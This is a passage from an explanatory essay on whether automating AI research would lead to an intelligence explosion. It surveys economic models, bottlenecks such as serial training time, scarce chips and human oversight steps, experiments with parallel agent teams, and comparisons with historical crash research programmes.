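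Trammell distinguishes two obstacles. One is *serial depth*: some calculations in a training run have to wait for earlier ones, so more chips allow more runs at once but do not necessarily make each run shorter. The other is coordination. A million AI researchers are useful only if they can find a million different things worth doing and learn from each other's results. Copies of an AI system should be easier to coordinate than people, since they can start with the same knowledge and share their records directly. He expects this to bring a large but limited one-time increase in how many can work together.

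Testing every possible model at once is not feasible. Even if each parameter in a 10-trillion-parameter model could take only two values, there would be 2^(10 trillion) models to test.

What happens after AI takes over AI research then depends on how quickly the tools for parallel work improve.

| Improvement in tools for parallel work | Result |
| --- | --- |
| At least as fast as the growth in research effort | The standard models' answer still holds |
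| Faster than technology in general, but slower than research effort | Progress still explodes, but more slowly |
| Only enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth | Progress may be faster than today, but does not keep accelerating |

Trammell still thinks automated research will probably lead to an explosion of technology, but he objects that forecasters have estimated its timing without this parameter. He does not estimate the parameter himself, so his argument shows that a ceiling must exist but not whether AI companies are near it. A milder version, which *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* credits to him, keeps λ but lets it fall as researchers multiply, because they would do the most easily divided work first. *GATE* (2025), another model of AI's effect on the economy, acknowledges a similar gap. Its single measure of computing power cannot represent steps that no amount of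 parallel hardware would speed up.

### Can training runs keep getting shorter?

Training a leading AI system can take months, and developers cannot fully use the system to build its successor until training ends. Forethought thinks this would probably delay an explosion rather than prevent it, because AI researchers would also work on shortening training. If they made training 30 times as efficient, a developer could make its next run a third as long and still have a tenfold gain left for a larger model.

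If the first run takes 60 days and each later run is 20% shorter than the one before, even an endless series of runs would fit into 300 days (60 / 0.2). Ord doubts that any real process could go on like this. He calls the time for one pass through the feedback loop the *generation time*, and proves that capability can grow without limit by a fixed date only if the generation time falls towards zero quickly enough. A loop in which an AI system rewrites the software around it can take seconds, while one that improves the main phase of training takes months, and one that replaces today's most advanced chipmaking technology would take decades. He expects the quick loops to run out of improvements if the slow ones make no progress.

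A minimum generation time sets a limit that parallel work can't remove, but progress can still be extremely fast. With month-long rounds, capability roughly triples in a year if each round improves it by 10%, and rises 4,096-fold if each round doubles it. Ord thinks growth could plausibly accelerate as AI takes over more of the loop, settle at a fast exponential rate once the loop can't get any shorter, and eventually level off.

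### Enough chips to test the ideas

AI researchers also need chips for experiments. If a company can afford only ten large experiments a year, a million extra researchers might help it choose better experiments, but would not let it run more of them.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how far researchers can make up for a shortage of chips. They collected data on staffing, wages and computing costs at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, and estimated the *elasticity of substitution* between researchers and chips. A value above 1 means extra researchers can replace chips fairly easily, and a value near 0 means research needs the two in fixed proportions.

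Whitfill and Wu estimated an elasticity of 2.58 when they counted raw computing power, but −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from 0, when they counted how many experiments near the size of a leading model each company could afford. Computing power became much cheaper over the period, but leading models grew so fast that an experiment near their size became more expensive. If research needs those large experiments, then with a fixed stock of chips progress could explode only if ideas became easier to find as AI improved, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

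Twenty-seven observations are too few to settle the question. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024, that every company's research computing was a third of its training computing in every year. This amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed, and they warn that the pessimistic estimate could be badly wrong as a result.

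Forethought argues that researchers could learn more from small experiments. OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. Better algorithms also reduce the computing power each experiment needs, and AI researchers could watch experiments constantly and stop them as soon as the answer was clear. But people who train large models report that changes that help a small model sometimes hurt a large one. Forethought guesses that, with the stock of chips fixed, each doubling of cumulative research would double the quality of AI software between 0.5 and 2 times. That range includes both accelerating progress (above 1) and slowing progress (below 1).

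### Faster thinking instead of more researchers

AI systems doing research might also think much faster than people. A 2025 thought experiment tries to isolate the effect of this speed by comparing three imaginary companies. Each gets 10 million chip-years of computing, but they have very different amounts of time to use it.

| | Slow company | Normal company | Automated company |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
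| Time to work | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers | 800, of median quality | 4,000, of mixed quality | 200,000, all world-class |
| Chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |

The automated company represents AI systems that think 50 times as fast as people, so they get 50 years of thought in one calendar year. The thought experiment's inventor guesses that the normal company would need at most a tenth of its year to match what the slow company achieves in its week. Moving from the normal company to the automated one is a similar step, so it should also speed up research at least tenfold, perhaps twentyfold. Anyone who disagrees has to explain why extra speed and staff would stop helping at about the level human researchers have reached.

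Making researchers faster helps more than increasing their number by the same factor. At λ = 0.4, having 50 times as many researchers is only as good as having the original group work about five times as fast. Having each researcher think 50 times as fast does not involve this loss.

Critics replied that the slow company looks hopeless partly because a large training run takes more than a week on any number of chips, a limit the reader is supposed to ignore. They also argued that a company that had always worked with so many chips and so little time would have developed different methods. Another objection was that a thousand research groups might discover the same 20 insights 50 times each.

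The training run is a problem for the automated company too. If it takes two months, researchers who think 50 times as fast have to wait what feels to them like more than eight years. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026), an AI agent spent several weeks researching new model designs, and for about 90% of that time it was queuing for chips or waiting for a model to train. If it had thought infinitely fast but run the same experiments, it would have finished only about 10% sooner. More chips would have shortened the queue, though, and a better thinker might have needed fewer experiments.

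### When people are the slow step

If AI can do only part of the research, people may set the pace. Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, gives the greatest possible speed-up when s workers share a job and only a fraction p of it can be divided among them:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If AI does 95% of a project and the other 5% has to wait for people, no amount of AI can make the project more than 20 times as fast.

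*The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) applies this idea to people who direct AI agents. It models a task as a series of decisions. A fixed share of them are novel, meaning that the agent can't tell what the person wants. The person has to specify those decisions, check the output and correct mistakes. In simulations where 30% of decisions were novel, a more capable agent that caught most of its own mistakes cut the human effort per decision by more than half. But a task twice as long still took twice as much human effort.

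Liang admits that this result follows almost directly from the assumption that the novel share stays fixed. He thinks that assumption would most likely fail if an agent could learn during the task. His model also does not cover AI systems that need no human direction, so it applies better to research that people do with AI than to the fully automated research that Trammell and Forethought have in mind.

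*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) instead assumes that the share of tasks only people can do shrinks as AI improves but never reaches zero. How fast it shrinks could determine whether growth becomes explosive. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) find in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if automation advances quickly enough. In their simple simulation, fully automating software research and 5% of research in other sectors leads to an explosion within six years. Trammell thinks forecasts of this kind need another parameter.

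### What happens when researchers add more agents

Trammell proposes an experiment in which researchers would give larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as training the small language model NanoGPT more efficiently, and measure how far each group got in a fixed time. Fixing the time separates the inefficiency of working in parallel from the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. The researchers could then see how many agents can work on a problem before extra ones start duplicating work, and whether better coordination tools raise that number.

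Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, came close to doing this. They gave up to 100 agents 12 hours on each of 12 tasks, which included writing fast code for chips and formalising a mathematical proof, and an automatic scorer picked the best result. When the agents worked alone, 50 of them achieved between 81% and 100% of the gain that 100 achieved. A single team of 100 with a shared forum did worse than a team of 64 on all four tasks where Wang and colleagues tested it.

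Ten separate teams of ten agents beat 100 lone agents on 10 of the 12 tasks, and beat the single large team by 8% to 30%. The number of useful agents therefore depended on how the researchers organised them, as Trammell would expect.

Wang and colleagues explain the poor returns from lone agents with a statistical model. If agents' scores vary at random, the best of N scores exceeds the average by roughly √(2 ln N) standard deviations. Going from 100 agents to 10,000 raises that advantage by only about 40%, whereas the growth formula with λ = 0.5 would make progress ten times as fast. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the first is about scores on one task and the second is about the rate of progress. But the model suggests that running more copies gives much weaker returns than a power law if the copies can't build on each other's work.

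*Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (Tan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared one agent with four independent agents that shared the same total budget. The four did 10% to 21% better on three tasks. On the task closest to AI research, improving how a small language model trains, they did no better than one. Four agents could still suit a sponsor in a hurry, because they can spend the same money sooner. However, agents tended to stop making progress well before the money ran out, so the single agent may also have reached its best result early. Wiping a team's memory from time to time and restarting it from its best solution did help. *AutoScientists* (2026) had more success with parallel work on a similar task. Its three teams of agents worked on different parts of the training process and found seven improvements between them.

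Unlike the two experiments above, *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) measured time directly, using teams of one to five agents and sets of 20 programming jobs. Amdahl's law limits five agents to about 3.6 times the speed of one when 18 of the jobs are independent, and to about 1.2 times when 16 depend on each other. The teams gained most on the mostly independent sets and almost nothing on the mostly dependent ones, and two of the three AI models fell short of the limit even on the mostly independent sets. Physical experiments can also run in parallel. *ENPIRE* (2026) gave each agent its own robot and found that adding agent-robot pairs sharply cut the time needed to find a reliable way of controlling the robots.

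The history of NanoGPT shows where such improvements come from. Programmers have competed for years to train it faster, and have made training 31 times as fast, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Imported ideas contributed a factor of 6.7, adapted ideas a factor of 3 and newly invented ideas a factor of 1.6. The imported ideas already existed, so a much larger group might have tried many of them at once, though some may have worked only after earlier changes. Invention has also become more important. Only one of the first 20 records used a newly invented idea, compared with a third of those set since January 2025.

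### How far the historical programmes apply to AI

The Manhattan Project and Operation Warp Speed saved time where their leaders could name several promising routes or start building before the tests were over. AI companies also have work of this kind. Fortune (2026) reports that Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who built a system that lets an agent run its own training experiments, told followers how a large lab could use the idea. A swarm of agents would improve small models, and the lab would try the most promising changes on larger and larger ones. This is very close to Nelson's advice to pursue many routes while they are cheap and then choose.

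Hanford shows the risk of relying on small AI models. DuPont's pilot reactor ran at too low a power to reveal the xenon problem. An AI company could similarly miss a fault that appears only in large models, and it may not have spare capacity, like Hanford's 500 spare tubes, to compensate.

AIs doing research may also be unusually likely to fail together because, as Trammell points out, copies of one model share the same biases. He suggests that quantum mechanics might have developed faster with one Einstein and one Bohr than with a hundred Einsteins. Ten million copies with the same mistaken belief would all fail at once, like parallel routes that rest on a single idea. The AI equivalent of Scherer's separate organisations might be using models from different developers, or training copies to think differently, which Trammell expects to become possible.

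The comparison is weaker for research that needs a new idea. Scherer's 1966 calculations assumed that researchers could identify many approaches at the start, each with some chance of success. Decades of spending on an HIV vaccine show how little money may achieve when researchers can't identify such approaches. AI systems might be better than people at finding them, but no historical programme can test this, because people did the thinking in all of them, at the usual speed. No sponsor multiplied its scientists a thousandfold, either. Warp Speed backed six vaccines, which is almost no evidence of whether λ would hold steady between a thousand researchers and a million.

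The vaccine comparison may also overstate how much time AI research needs for steps that must happen in sequence. As Liang notes, clinical trials would still take years even if an AI system could design the perfect drug in seconds. Software research has no patients to follow, and the length of a training run is partly an economic choice. Forethought expects companies to choose much shorter runs if a model would otherwise be out of date by the time it was ready.

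AI research can also change its own tools. A better AI system could help its developers design the next experiment, shorten the next training run and coordinate more agents, so each success might lower the serial floor for the next. At Hanford, the tools that set the serial floor stayed much the same, because producing plutonium did not help DuPont build faster.
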